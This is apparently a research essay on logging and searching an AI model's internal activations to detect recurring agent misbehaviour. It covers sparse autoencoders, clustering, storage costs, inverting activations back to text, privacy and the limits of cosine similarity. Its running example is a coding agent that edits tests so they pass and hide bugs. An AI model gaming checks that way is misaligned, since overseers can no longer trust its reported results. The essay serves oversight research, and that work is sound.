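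The accuracy results were mixed. The researchers tested whether each method could recover a known difference, scoring 1 for a match and 0.5 for a related answer. For films of different genres, the SAE averaged 0.75 and the language model 0.90. For answers rewritten in different tones, the SAE scored 0.80 and the language model 0.78. In comparisons among many models, the SAE's hypotheses were confirmed more often when checked. With only two collections, the language model did about as well, and its hypotheses sometimes covered slightly more of the documents.

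Features can also reveal unexpected pairings. The researchers measured how much more often two features occur together than chance would predict:

association = ln[*p*(both) / (*p*(first) × *p*(second))] / −ln *p*(both)

The co-occurrence score is 0 for unrelated features and 1 for features that always occur together. If two features each appear in 1 per cent of documents and both appear in 0.5 per cent, the score is about 0.74. To remove obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet", the software discards pairs with similar descriptions. In one test, researchers hid ten texts with an odd combination, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) method found the combination, while a language model that read the whole collection found it only for some orderings of the texts. The SAE method can therefore find patterns in 1 per cent of a collection, at least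 when the pairing is this striking.

The same method found a trigger phrase in the training data of Tulu-3, an open model. In a sample of 10,000 examples, features for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompt correlated with a feature for "hope" in the answer. The researchers read the examples and found that many answers ended with "I hope it is correct". They then tested Tulu-3 on new prompts and found that it had learned to add the phrase. Problems with several parts and a named character triggered it most, including some programming problems. The language-model baseline had missed the correlation. A count of common phrases might well have found this one, since the wording never changed, but it would not have shown which kind of prompt triggered it.

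### Grouping documents by their features

To cluster documents, the researchers reduced each document's vector to its set of active features and grouped documents whose sets had the highest Jaccard similarity, the measure that MinHash estimates. They could also keep only the features related to a chosen theme. For 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems, they kept the 500 features closest to "step by step reasoning", and the resulting groups reflected how the solutions were written. Solutions in one group used words such as "first" and "then", those in another used "so" and "since", and those in a third went straight to the calculations.

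A search for behaviour needs this kind of grouping. In a log of coding agents, a developer could keep features about testing and discard those about billing or Python, but would have to know roughly where to look. The groups were also less distinct than those based on subject matter. When a language model reassigned solutions using only the group descriptions, it returned 55 to 75 per cent of each group's members to their original group. For the subject-matter groups, which came from ordinary embeddings, the figures were 42, 94 and 98 per cent.

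All these results come from running Llama on text that other models had written and applying the SAE to Llama's activations, not to those of the model under study. The method can therefore find properties of the text that are hard to search for by wording, but it cannot detect anything the original model computed that is not reflected in the text.

A developer could train an SAE on the agent's own activations and apply the same pooling and counting to an activation log. It is an open question whether the features would reveal more than a reader model does, and the developer would also have to address practical limits. The service that the researchers used accepted at most 2,048 tokens, far fewer than a typical agent session contains. About 4,000 of its features had no description, possibly because the company that supplied the SAE had removed many harmful features. A search for unsafe behaviour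 would need those features most.

Another way to make the groups reflect behaviour is to add information about the outcome. In *BEHAVIORBOX*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) looked for kinds of text that one model predicts better than another. They took a 768-number embedding of each word, appended the probability that each model gave the word, and trained an SAE on the combined vectors. Two numbers among 770 would hardly affect the training, so they scaled up the probabilities to make up 70 per cent of the vector's length. A developer could similarly append whether the tests passed or whether the agent had edited them, though each addition relies on a guess about what matters.

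### Giving a group a name

Clustering and feature counting both produce numbered patterns. The easiest way to interpret one is to list the vocabulary words closest to its direction, as in the hidden-word test. This works when the pattern is about a word, but a pattern such as "the agent hides a failure" may not match any single word.

The usual way to name a pattern is to show a language model texts where the pattern is strong and texts where it is absent, and ask how they differ. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* used ten of each. Peng and colleagues describe a way to check the answer. Another model judges whether each text in a set contains the proposed concept, and the software measures how well those judgements agree with the pattern's actual values. A description that fails this check is a bad name, even if it sounds right. Tjuatja and Neubig let their labelling model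 keep, replace or reject its first label in a second round, but they still had to rewrite some labels by hand and throw out groups with nothing in common.

An accurate label may still leave out the behaviour that matters. If every session in a group involves billing software and a weakened test, the label may mention only billing. Rumbelow suggests comparing each group with its neighbours. The weakened test would then distinguish this group from a nearby group of honest billing sessions. This method is untested, but it resembles what a reviewer would naturally do.

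Natural language autoencoders describe an activation without using the surrounding text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them at Anthropic from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards descriptions from which the reconstructor can recover the original:

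loss = average of ‖**h** − reconstruction(description(**h**))‖²

where **h** is the activation. The trained versions recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in activations. Nothing in this loss requires the descriptions to be readable or true. They stay readable mainly because both copies start by learning from ordinary summaries, and a penalty discourages the verbalizer from straying far from that style.

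The descriptions often contain false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that does not appear in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than specific ones, and that claims repeated at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. They advise reading the descriptions for themes and checking any important claim by other means.

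One of their investigations resembles a search for recurring behaviour. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In five such sessions, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned that language long before the model began writing in it, and suggested that the model had taken the user for a non-native speaker of English. The same mistaken assumption appeared in every session, though in different words. This pattern led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. However, the researchers started from sessions with a visible fault, so they explained a known behaviour rather than discovering a new one.

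The researchers also suggest that software could search or cluster the descriptions of many activations, so that an activation log could be analysed with the usual tools for text. But each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every activation in a 10,000-token session would mean generating 5 million tokens. Describing 20 members of a group takes only 10,000, so it makes more sense to cluster the activations first and use descriptions to name the groups. False claims would remain a risk, because a verbalizer that keeps making the same mistake would produce a convincing recurring theme.

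### Behaviour that unfolds over many steps

Test tampering usually takes several steps. The agent runs the tests, sees a failure, perhaps tries a repair, edits the test and runs everything again. No single activation needs to represent all of these steps. If each step belongs to a named group, the session can be written as a short sequence of labels, and software can search for sequences that recur.

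Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, provide a basis for such labels. They studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. They averaged each model's own activations over each sentence of its reasoning, then trained very small SAEs on the averages. The SAEs they selected had only 5 to 15 features, compared with 65,536 in the SAE for comparing documents. That is too few to describe individual words, so the features have to describe the broadest differences between sentences, such as whether the model is checking a result or setting itself a new goal.

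A language model named each feature from 100 sentences in which the feature was strongest and 100 chosen at random from the same group, to avoid a name that fits only the strongest examples. For one model with 15 categories, 14 of the names matched labels that people had written. The categories were also stable when the researchers retrained that SAE five times from different random starting points. Across these runs, 93.3 per cent of features had a close match in the other runs, compared with about 30 per cent reported for large SAEs.

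These groups describe what the model is doing and come from its own activations, which makes them the best evidence here that clustering can find behaviour. The price is that 15 categories leave no room for anything rare. Tampering would probably be counted as ordinary editing or checking. A developer could look for it in the order of the steps instead:

- Billing session: run tests, failure, edit program, run tests, failure, edit test, run tests, pass
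- JavaScript session: run tests, failure, edit test, run tests, pass

Both end with "failure, edit test, run tests, pass", though they differ in language and length. To find such endings without knowing them in advance, software could count every short sequence of labels and report those that occur more often than expected from the frequencies of the individual labels. Suppose failures make up 10 per cent of all steps, test edits 5 per cent, test runs 20 per cent and passes 10 per cent. If steps were independent, the four would occur in this order at about one position in 10,000, or about 100 times in a log of a million steps. A count of 5,000 would be worth investigating. But steps are far from independent, since a test run always leads to a pass or a failure, so a better baseline would account for which steps usually follow which.

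Longer sequences are more likely to contain a labelling error. If the software labels each step correctly 90 per cent of the time, and errors are independent, it labels all four steps of a four-step sequence correctly only 66 per cent of the time. Allowing one mismatch would recover most of the missed sequences but would also produce more accidental matches.

There appears to be no published test of this on activations from agent sessions. The closest is a feature of the Qwen tree that lets a user pick several groups and find places where consecutive tokens fall into them in order. Choosing the groups for "was", for verbs such as "inaugurated" and for "in" returns the expected phrases. This shows that sequences of groups can be searched over three words, but doesn't test whether the method works over three hundred steps.

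For coding agents, the tool calls in the transcript are a simpler source of labels. They record which file the agent edited and whether the tests passed, so software could build both sequences above without activations. However, an agent that corrects a faulty test would produce the same sequence as one that edits a test to hide a bug. Activations would be worth adding only if they gave those two edits different labels.

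## What would it cost to store and search such a log?

The size of an activation log depends on the width of the residual stream, the number of layers kept, the bytes per number and the number of tokens. Take a model with 80 layers and a residual stream 8,192 numbers wide, which is the shape of Llama 3.3 70B. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per number:

one token at one layer = 8,192 × 2 = 16,384 bytes

one token at all layers = 16,384 × 80 = 1,310,720 bytes

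The table extends this to larger logs, stored either as full vectors or as product-quantization codes. The last two rows are for 481 million transcripts, the number Anthropic has searched, with an assumed 50 turns each.

| What the log keeps | Full vectors | 64-byte codes |
|---|---|---|
| One token, one layer | 16 kilobytes | 64 bytes |
| One token, all layers | 1.3 megabytes | 5 kilobytes |
| A trillion tokens, one layer | 16 petabytes | 64 terabytes |
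| A trillion tokens, all layers | 1.3 exabytes | 5 petabytes |
| 481 million transcripts, one vector per turn | 394 terabytes | 1.5 terabytes |
| 481 million transcripts, one vector each | 8 terabytes | 31 gigabytes |

Past list prices for standard cloud storage have been close to 20 dollars per terabyte per month. At that price, storing one layer's activations for a trillion tokens would cost about 328,000 dollars a month as full vectors and 1,300 dollars a month as codes.

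Each way of saving space loses information. A developer who stores only one layer can't later recheck old sessions at a layer where tampering shows more clearly. Averaging over turns, and especially over whole sessions, can hide a brief unsafe act. The 64-byte codes lose fine distinctions because they have only a sixteenth of a bit for each of the 8,192 numbers.

### The budget at a large provider's scale

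Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, put the traffic through Google's model APIs, the interfaces that other companies' software uses, at about 22 billion tokens per minute in July, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier. By late October it had reached nearly 32 billion, according to his statement in Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026). That is about 46 trillion tokens a day. Google doesn't publish the dimensions of its Gemini models, but if they had the shape of the example model, the log would grow as follows:

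| One layer, every token | Full vectors | 64-byte codes |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 755 petabytes | 2.9 petabytes |
| 30 days | 22.6 exabytes | 88 petabytes |
| Monthly cost of holding 30 days | 453 million dollars | 1.8 million dollars |

The APIs carry only part of Google's traffic. PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* gives a total of more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across the company's products. Logging all of them would add about 205 petabytes of codes a month.

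These figures may overstate how much a log must store. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* points out that such totals mainly measure computing effort rather than use. For example, an agent often resends the whole conversation at every turn. Over 50 turns of 200 tokens each, the model receives 255,000 tokens in all, although the finished transcript contains only 10,000. A log needs to store each token's activations only once, because later tokens don't change them. How much this reduces the budget depends on how Google counts resent tokens.

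Google DeepMind (2025) has already stored data on this scale, using about 110 petabytes to produce Gemma Scope 2, a set of SAEs and related tools for its open Gemma 3 models. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, trained the SAEs on activations from three places in every layer of five models. In the example, 110 petabytes would hold full vectors for three and a half hours of API traffic, or codes for more than a month. The activations came from text like Gemma's training data and from public collections of prompts, not from customers' sessions, so the project shows that a developer can store this much data but not that any developer has logged production use.

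### Compression between the extremes

Geiger compared two ways of compressing activations for nearest-neighbour search. The near-lossless method uses zeros in the data to save space, rescales the values between their minimum and maximum, rounds them to fewer bits and saves them in a file format that stores each column together. The other method reduces each vector to a short fingerprint of its leading principal components and some summary statistics. Geiger tested both on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, then on activations from a custom GPT-2 and an open language model. The near-lossless method preserved the true neighbours almost perfectly with moderate compression. The fingerprints shrank the data far more but lost some of the neighbours. Geiger's abstract gives no compression ratios, so it can't be used to estimate a budget.

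Parts of the near-lossless method may not work well on the residual stream. Few of the stream's values are exactly zero, so the method can gain little from sparsity. Massive activations also interfere with the rescaling. If one coordinate has a value of 1,000 and the rest lie between −2 and 2, then 256 evenly spaced levels are about 4 apart, and nearly all the ordinary values round to the same one or two levels. A developer could avoid this by rescaling each coordinate separately. Reducing every number from 16 bits to 8 would then halve the log, but a trillion tokens would still take up 8 petabytes.

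An SAE converts the dense residual stream vector into a small number of active features. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs with targets of about 10 to 150 active features per token. Storing a feature's number and strength takes 5 bytes, so 100 features take 500 bytes, about 33 times less than the full vector. Those 500 bytes are several times larger than a 64-byte code, but a developer can count the features and read their descriptions. The log omits anything the SAE fails to reconstruct, including any behaviour for which it has no feature.

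*Binarized activations for post-hoc interpretability and representation analysis in deep neural networks* (2025), a thesis, goes further by discarding strength and keeping only whether each unit in a ReLU layer (a layer that sets negative values to zero) is on or off. It reports 60-fold compression and explanations of a network's decisions comparable to those from established methods. The residual stream has no natural off state, but a developer could centre it and store only the sign of each coordinate, which would take 1,024 bytes per token.

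### Four designs

A developer could keep every activation, keep a sample, keep only codes, or keep the text and recompute activations when needed. The table compares these designs for a trillion tokens at one layer, with text stored at 4 bytes per token. The recomputation estimate is for a search at layer 40.

| Design | Storage | Storage cost per month | Work for one pass over the whole log | Main loss |
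|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every activation | 16 petabytes | $328,000 | Reading 16 petabytes | Other layers |
| 1 per cent of sessions | 164 terabytes | $3,300 | Reading 164 terabytes | Most rare repeats |
| Codes only | 64 terabytes | $1,300 | Reading 64 terabytes | Fine distinctions |
| Text, with recomputation | 4 terabytes | $80 | 97,000 hours on a graphics processor | Speed |

An index makes the first three designs much faster to search. A drive that reads 7 gigabytes per second would need 27 days to read all the full vectors and two and a half hours to read the codes. If inverted lists limit a query to 0.1 per cent of the log, those times fall to 39 minutes for the full vectors and 9 seconds for the codes. Building the index takes longer. If the build time of the kNN-LM index grew in proportion to the number and length of the vectors, indexing a trillion vectors eight times as long as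 that index's would take about 155,000 processor-hours, or roughly a week on 1,000 processors.

Sampling harms a search for repeats more than it does most statistics. Suppose 100 sessions contain test tampering and the developer keeps a random 1 per cent of all sessions. The sample has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one of the 100, but only a 26 per cent chance of including at least two, the minimum for a recurrence. If 500 sessions contain the behaviour, the chance of including at least two rises to 96 per cent. Sampling therefore works best for finding common patterns. It also works better when the developer has already found one incident, since one further match is then enough. Developers could keep full activations for every session that another monitor flags and add a random sample for comparison, but this would favour behaviours they already know how to detect.

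### What recomputation requires

Running a transcript through the example model takes about 70 billion multiplications per token, one for each parameter. A search at layer 40 needs only the first half of the model, or about 35 billion multiplications per token. At the 100 trillion multiplications per second assumed earlier, processing a trillion tokens would take 97,000 hours on one graphics processor. At two dollars an hour, that costs about 194,000 dollars, less than storing the full vectors for a month. This estimate leaves out the extra computation for attention in long sessions.

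Recomputation therefore makes sense when searches of the whole log are rare, and several queries can share one pass. For frequent searches, codes are far cheaper, because recomputing the whole log once costs as much as storing the codes for about 12 years. The designs also work well together. If the codes select 1,000 candidate sessions of 10,000 tokens each, one processor can replay them for reranking in about an hour.

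The replay has to use the weights of the model that ran the original session, because a newer model's activations may not be comparable with those from the incident or with any stored codes. The example model's weights take up only 140 gigabytes, so storage is not an obstacle. For as long as the log remains useful, the developer also has to guard the weights against theft and maintain software that can run the old model.

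The transcript must also be complete, including the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), tool call results and any reasoning hidden from the user. TOPLOC's tests suggest that omitting even a short instruction could matter.

A developer without the old weights can still run every transcript through one fixed model. This makes sessions from all versions comparable, but it shows only how that model processes the text.

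### Recording during a live session

Recording activations while the model serves users avoids running it a second time, but adds work to a system where speed matters. If a server generates 10,000 tokens per second across many users, copying one layer's activations means moving 164 megabytes per second, and copying all 80 layers means moving 13 gigabytes per second. The model can process prompts much faster than it can generate text. At 100,000 prompt tokens per second, one layer would produce 1.6 gigabytes per second and all 80 would produce 131, about twice what a current standard connection between a graphics processor and the rest of the server can carry.

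Servers already hold much more data per token than one layer's activation. During a session, serving software caches attention data for every token so that the model doesn't have to compute it again. For Llama 3.3 70B, this cache takes up about 328 kilobytes per token, 20 times as much as one layer's activation. But the software discards the cache after use, whereas a log has to be kept.

Compressing each vector to a 64-byte code on the graphics processor before copying it would further reduce the traffic, to 640 kilobytes per second for the server generating 10,000 tokens per second. To find the closest codebook entries, the processor compares each of the vector's 8,192 numbers with 256 possible values. This takes about 2.1 million multiplications, or 0.003 per cent of the work the model does for the token.

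These calculations measure the volume of data copied, but the slowdown depends on how the software makes the copies. If the model pauses until each copy finishes, small delays can add up across thousands of steps. Copying in the background while the next layer runs should cause less delay. A developer would have to measure the slowdown on the live system, or could avoid it by replaying the transcripts later on spare machines.

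### Recovering the text from the activations

A list of 8,192 numbers may look anonymous. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that for standard transformers it almost certainly identifies the text that produced it. If *s* and *s*′ are two different prompts and **r**(*s*) is the activation at the last token of *s*, then with probability one

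*s* ≠ *s*′ implies **r**(*s*) ≠ **r**(*s*′)

The proof treats the distance between the two activations as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with zero volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights for which the distance isn't zero. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of being in that set, and they show that ordinary training can't move the weights into it. Someone could still build a model with collisions on purpose, for example by giving two words the same embedding.

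The theorem guarantees a difference but not a large one. The researchers therefore compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions in any model or layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last.

The recovery algorithm, SIPIT, needs the model's weights and the activation at every position of one layer. The first activation depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries tokens until one reproduces that activation. It keeps that token, then does the same for the second position, and so on to the end of the text. A prompt of *T* tokens takes at most *T* × *V* trials, where *V* is the vocabulary size, and trying likely candidates first makes the search much shorter.

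SIPIT exactly recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts from GPT-2 Small. Each took 28 seconds on average, compared with more than an hour when the algorithm tried tokens in random order. SIPIT also recovered 50 prompts of 10 tokens from a version of Llama-3.1-8B with its weights rounded to 4 bits, taking about nine minutes for each. At that rate, a 10,000-token session would take more than six days on one processor, which is too slow for reading a whole log but not for reading a chosen person's sessions.

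*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes, however, that transformers are not invertible in the strict mathematical sense, and an arbitrary input constructed to reproduce a model's output may look nothing like the original. They become invertible when the possible inputs are restricted, for example to sequences of real tokens. An attacker who wants to read a transcript can use that restriction, as SIPIT does.

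How much protection a log needs thus depends on its design. A log with the full activation of every token at one layer contains what SIPIT requires. If a log keeps only the activation of each session's last token, the text is recoverable in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work. Their theorem doesn't cover activations averaged over many tokens.

It is harder to judge whether codes would reveal the text. SIPIT's guarantee holds only while the error in each activation is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates, and compressing an activation to 64 bytes could easily introduce a larger error. The test with rounded weights didn't compress the activations themselves, so it doesn't show whether SIPIT would work on codes. But 17 bits are enough to identify a token in a vocabulary of 128,000, and each code has 512 bits. An attacker could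 compute the code for each candidate token and look for a match, so if the log stores one code per token, it would be unwise to assume that compression hides the text. One code per session can't identify every possible long text, but an attacker could still use it to check a guess.

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that a system that stores these activations is in effect storing the user's words, and should have the same data-protection duties. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in 2024 that a model's parameters are not personal data, but they point out that this argument concerns training data and doesn't address the activations computed when someone uses the model. Their conclusion is a legal argument rather than a ruling, but it is a sensible default for anyone designing a log. When a user deletes a conversation, the developer would also have to delete its vectors and codes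 from the index. Exemplar Partitioning would need further work, because a deleted session may have supplied the exemplar that defines a group.

### Contracts that forbid storage

Some business customers have zero-data-retention agreements. Under the terms that Anthropic's *Zero data retention* describes for its coding tool, the company doesn't store prompts or responses after it returns an answer, except where it must to comply with the law or prevent misuse. Per-token activations would preserve the same text in another form, so storing them would defeat the purpose of such an agreement even if it mentioned only prompts and responses. The activations can't be recomputed later either, because no transcript remains.

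A search for recurring behaviour conflicts with these terms. In its September 2026 announcement *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic argues that checking each interaction and discarding it at once isn't enough, because sophisticated misuse can spread across many sessions and accounts. It therefore introduced 30-day retention with its Claude Fable 5 model, under a policy it dates from June 9, 2026. Many customers in regulated industries found this retention hard to accept.

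The proposed compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets customers keep the data in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of the data for signs of serious misuse and alert the customer to any they find, without requiring review by Anthropic's staff. Anthropic planned to phase the system in from autumn 2026. According to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*, OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier.

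The announcement describes conversation data and doesn't mention activations. Customers who choose this option pay their cloud provider for storage, reads and transfers, so adding activations would raise their costs. A customer that uses a billion tokens a month would store about 4 gigabytes of text. One layer of full activations would add 16 terabytes, at about 330 dollars for each month of data kept, while codes would add 64 gigabytes. Searching across customers would also become harder. If the billing session belongs to one bank and the JavaScript session to another, the developer has to send the query to both stores or collect codes from both in one place. Collecting the codes gives up some of the separation that the customers wanted.

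A developer could instead run its probes during the session, keep only their scores and discard the activations. Anthropic already does something similar by retaining the results of its safety classifiers, even for customers with zero-retention agreements. A score takes up a few bytes and reveals far less than an activation does. Scores are enough to match sessions against a library of known patterns, but a developer who discovers a new form of tampering can't search earlier sessions for it.

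## Does closeness mean the same behaviour?

A search for recurring behaviour assumes that when two activations are close, the model was in a similar internal state, and that when its internal states were similar, it behaved in the same way. An index with perfect recall guarantees only that the activations are close, so both assumptions need separate evidence.

Even identical states don't guarantee identical behaviour, because models usually choose each token at random from the probabilities they compute. If a state gives a 30 per cent chance of editing the test and a 70 per cent chance of repairing the program, two sessions in that state would act differently 42 per cent of the time. This problem is easier to avoid than the other weaknesses, because a developer can compare activations recorded just after the agent writes the edit, when the choice is already part of the input.

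### Close activations may share only a topic

As with clustering, the topic of a session can outweigh the behaviour. Suppose the topic contributes a part of length 3 to the session's vector and the behaviour a part of length 1, and that the parts for different topics and behaviours are all perpendicular. A billing session with tampering then has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with an honest billing session, but only 0.1 with a tampering session on another topic. A search for sessions similar to the first would list honest billing sessions ahead of tampering sessions on other topics.

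Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, found a similar problem in detectors that check whether a case breaks a written rule, such as a limit on how long a company may keep personal data. One detector was a simple probe on the activations of Llama-3.2-1B. Its direction is the average activation of compliant texts minus the average of violating ones, and a new text's score is its inner product with that direction. The researchers tested it on cases from 20 regulatory fields, after removing the part of each text that stated the outcome. They then refitted it on altered texts:

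| Text given to the probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Correct rule and scenario | 0.952 |
| Scenario without a rule | 0.955 |
| Scenario with a shuffled rule | 0.955 |
| Scenario with a rule from another field | 0.955 |
| Rule without a scenario | 0.563 |

Removing the rule made no difference, so the probe was probably detecting scenarios that sound like violations. Even a direction fitted to separate positive from negative film reviews averaged 0.914 on the same cases, which suggests that much of the signal came from tone.

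In data like these, the scenario alone is nearly enough to determine the answer. The researchers therefore built 200 templates, each with two rules and two scenarios. In one template, the first rule lets a bank use simplified checks on dormant accounts below 1,000 dollars for retail customers and below 5,000 dollars for institutions. The second rule swaps these limits. The scenarios describe a retail account and an institutional account, each holding 2,500 dollars. The retail case breaks only the first rule, and the institutional case breaks only the second. Each rule and each scenario appears once with each answer, so a detector has to use both the rule and the scenario.

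On this benchmark, a classifier based on word counts scored exactly 0.5. The original type of probe scored 0.50 to 0.54 across three models, as did three guard models, which are language models trained to flag unacceptable text. One guard model, LPG, takes the rule as a separate input. It identified the right clause more than 90 per cent of the time, but replacing that clause with its permissive counterpart changed the verdict in only 7 per cent of cases. Training new probes on the crossed cases raised the best score to 0.670. An ordinary Llama model scored 0.507 when it had to answer immediately, but 0.849 on a sample of 40 templates when it could reason first.

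The audit is indirect evidence about activation logs, because the detectors classified written cases rather than a model's own actions, and most of the tests used small models. However, topic probably misleads a nearest-neighbour search more than it misleads these probes, since the search has no labels to correct it. The result for reasoning is more hopeful, because an agent that compares the specification with the test before editing may leave clearer traces in its later activations than a model that reads a case once. There appears to be no published test of this.

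Format also affected the probe, which reads the last token. Its AUROC fell to 0.668 when the text ended with the rule instead of the case. This is another reason to record activations at a fixed marker.

### Matched controls

A study of recurrence needs pairs of sessions with the same topic but different behaviour, and pairs with the same behaviour but different topics. Suppose a search starts from a billing session in which the model tampers with something. If honest billing sessions match it as closely as other tampering sessions do, the search is matching the topic of billing rather than the tampering.

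A developer could adapt the crossed design to test tampering. Suppose a program calculates the price of a 100-dollar item, and its test wrongly expects 95. The agent changes the expected price to whatever the program outputs, which is right or wrong depending on the specification:

| Specification | Agent changes the test to expect 90 | Agent changes the test to expect 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent discount | Correction | Tampering |
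| No discount | Tampering | Correction |

The two tampering sessions share neither the specification nor the edit, but each correction shares either the specification or the edit with each tampering session. A search that relies on wording would therefore rank the true match last of the three candidates. Random guessing would rank it first a third of the time. The developer could repeat the set in other projects and programming languages to add pairs with different topics.

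### The same behaviour may leave distant activations

A search can also miss a recurring behaviour if the model's activations differ between occurrences. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) measured how well closeness in behaviour matches closeness in activations, using 5,000 English nouns and eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

They measured behaviour with two word games. In forced choice, the model saw a word and 16 candidates, and picked the two most closely related to it. Over 313 rounds, each word met every other word once. In free association, the model produced five words in response to each word, and the researchers repeated this 126 times. Two words were close in behaviour if the model gave similar responses to both. The researchers compared this with the cosine similarity of the words' centred activations at each layer, taking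 the activations in four ways:

| Source of the word's activation | Correlation with forced choice | Correlation with free association | Depth of best match with forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over 50 ordinary sentences | 0.35 | 0.14 | About 72% |
| A question about the word's meaning | 0.43 | 0.18 | About 30% |
| Forced-choice instructions | 0.46 | 0.20 | About 30% |
| Free-association instructions | 0.46 | 0.20 | About 30% |

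The correlations are averages over all layers and models. For individual models, they ranged from 0.08 for Qwen2.5-7B with averaged sentences to 0.55 for Gemma-2-9B with the forced-choice instructions. A layer that works well for one way of taking activations may therefore work badly for another.

The overlap between neighbour lists is more relevant to a search. With forced choice, on average, 20 per cent of a word's five nearest neighbours in activation space were also among its five nearest in behaviour. The overlap rose to 29 per cent for lists of 200. With free association, it was at most 18 per cent. The overlap was usually highest around layers 8 to 12 for activations from prompts about the word, and around layer 23 for averaged sentences.

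These overlaps are far above chance, which would give 0.1 per cent for lists of five and 4 per cent for lists of 200. But most neighbours in activation space were not neighbours in behaviour. The activation lists agreed much better with a consensus of the other models' activations, at 51 to 56 per cent. So the neighbourhoods seem to reflect what models generally represent about words more than how a particular model responds to them.

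Single nouns are very different from agent behaviour, and noise in the word games may have lowered the overlap. Still, the study is a reason not to treat an empty result as evidence that a behaviour has not recurred.

### The measure itself can be arbitrary

A search also relies on the chosen measure capturing the similarities that matter. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows that cosine similarity can depend on arbitrary details of training.

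A recommender might score films by the inner product of a user vector and a film vector. If two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), their cosine is 0. If we multiply the first coordinate of every film by three and divide the first coordinate of every user by three, the recommendations stay the same. For example, a user at (2, 1) moves to (2/3, 1) and still gives the first film a score of 3. But the film vectors are now (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine is 0.8. If training doesn't favour one scaling over the other, we can learn little about the films from their cosine.

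The proof covers linear models that approximate a table of users and items, trained with a penalty on the product of the two sets of vectors. If the penalty applies to each set separately, the solution is unique apart from rotations, which don't change cosines. Steck and colleagues expect similar or larger problems in deep networks but don't prove that they occur.

In a reply titled *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, Bouhsine (2026) attributes the problem to training rather than to cosine similarity, and argues that keeping every vector at length 1 during training removes the freedom to rescale. Scaling the vectors to length 1 after training doesn't help, because any stretching has already changed their directions. Bouhsine accepts that the problem remains in deep networks and in any model trained without this constraint. Language models normally don't keep their residual-stream activations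 at length 1, so the reply gives little reason to trust cosine similarity on an activation log.

*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) tested the effect in two small image classifiers. Cain transformed a hidden layer and adjusted the next layer to compensate, which left every prediction unchanged. The lists of ten nearest neighbours before and after had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.72. Two lists of ten with that similarity share about 8.4 items, so about 16 per cent of the neighbours changed, although Cain interprets the result as about 28 per cent.

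The argument applies less directly to transformers. Before each block, the model rescales the activation by its overall size, so stretching one coordinate would affect all the others and usually change the output. Rotating the residual stream is still possible, but it doesn't alter cosines. A fixed model also has fixed coordinates, so an activation's neighbours won't change from one day to the next. But training a language model doesn't directly reward a high cosine between sessions with the same behaviour, so a developer has to test whether a high cosine corresponds to shared behaviour.

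*Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2024) describes a way to inspect individual matches. The method transforms embeddings so that most axes have a recognisable meaning, writes the cosine similarity as a sum of contributions from the axes, and selects the statistically significant ones. If it worked on activations, a developer could see whether two of them matched because both involved billing or because both involved something closer to tampering.

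### What a score of 0.8 means

Even when a measure ranks sessions well, the developer needs a threshold for calling a session a match. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compared six text-embedding models on pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. The models ranked the pairs about equally well, but pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.76 out of 1 with one model and 0.19 with another. A threshold of 0.8 accepted between 17.5 and 84.5 per cent of the pairs, depending on the model.

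Tacheny corrected this by fitting an increasing curve from each model's cosine scores to the human ratings. At a threshold of 0.8, the share of accepted pairs that were truly similar ranged from 29 to 73 per cent across models before calibration and from 79 to 86 per cent afterwards. A developer could ask reviewers whether pairs of sessions show the same behaviour and fit a similar curve to their answers for each layer and model version. This would make scores easier to interpret, but an increasing curve doesn't change their order, so the JavaScript session would still rank below honest billing sessions.

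One curve may not suit every kind of text, either. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) found that cosine in BERT underestimates how similar people judge frequent words to be. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) proposes a simple check for whether cosine is reliable with a given text encoder.

### Could the match be chance?

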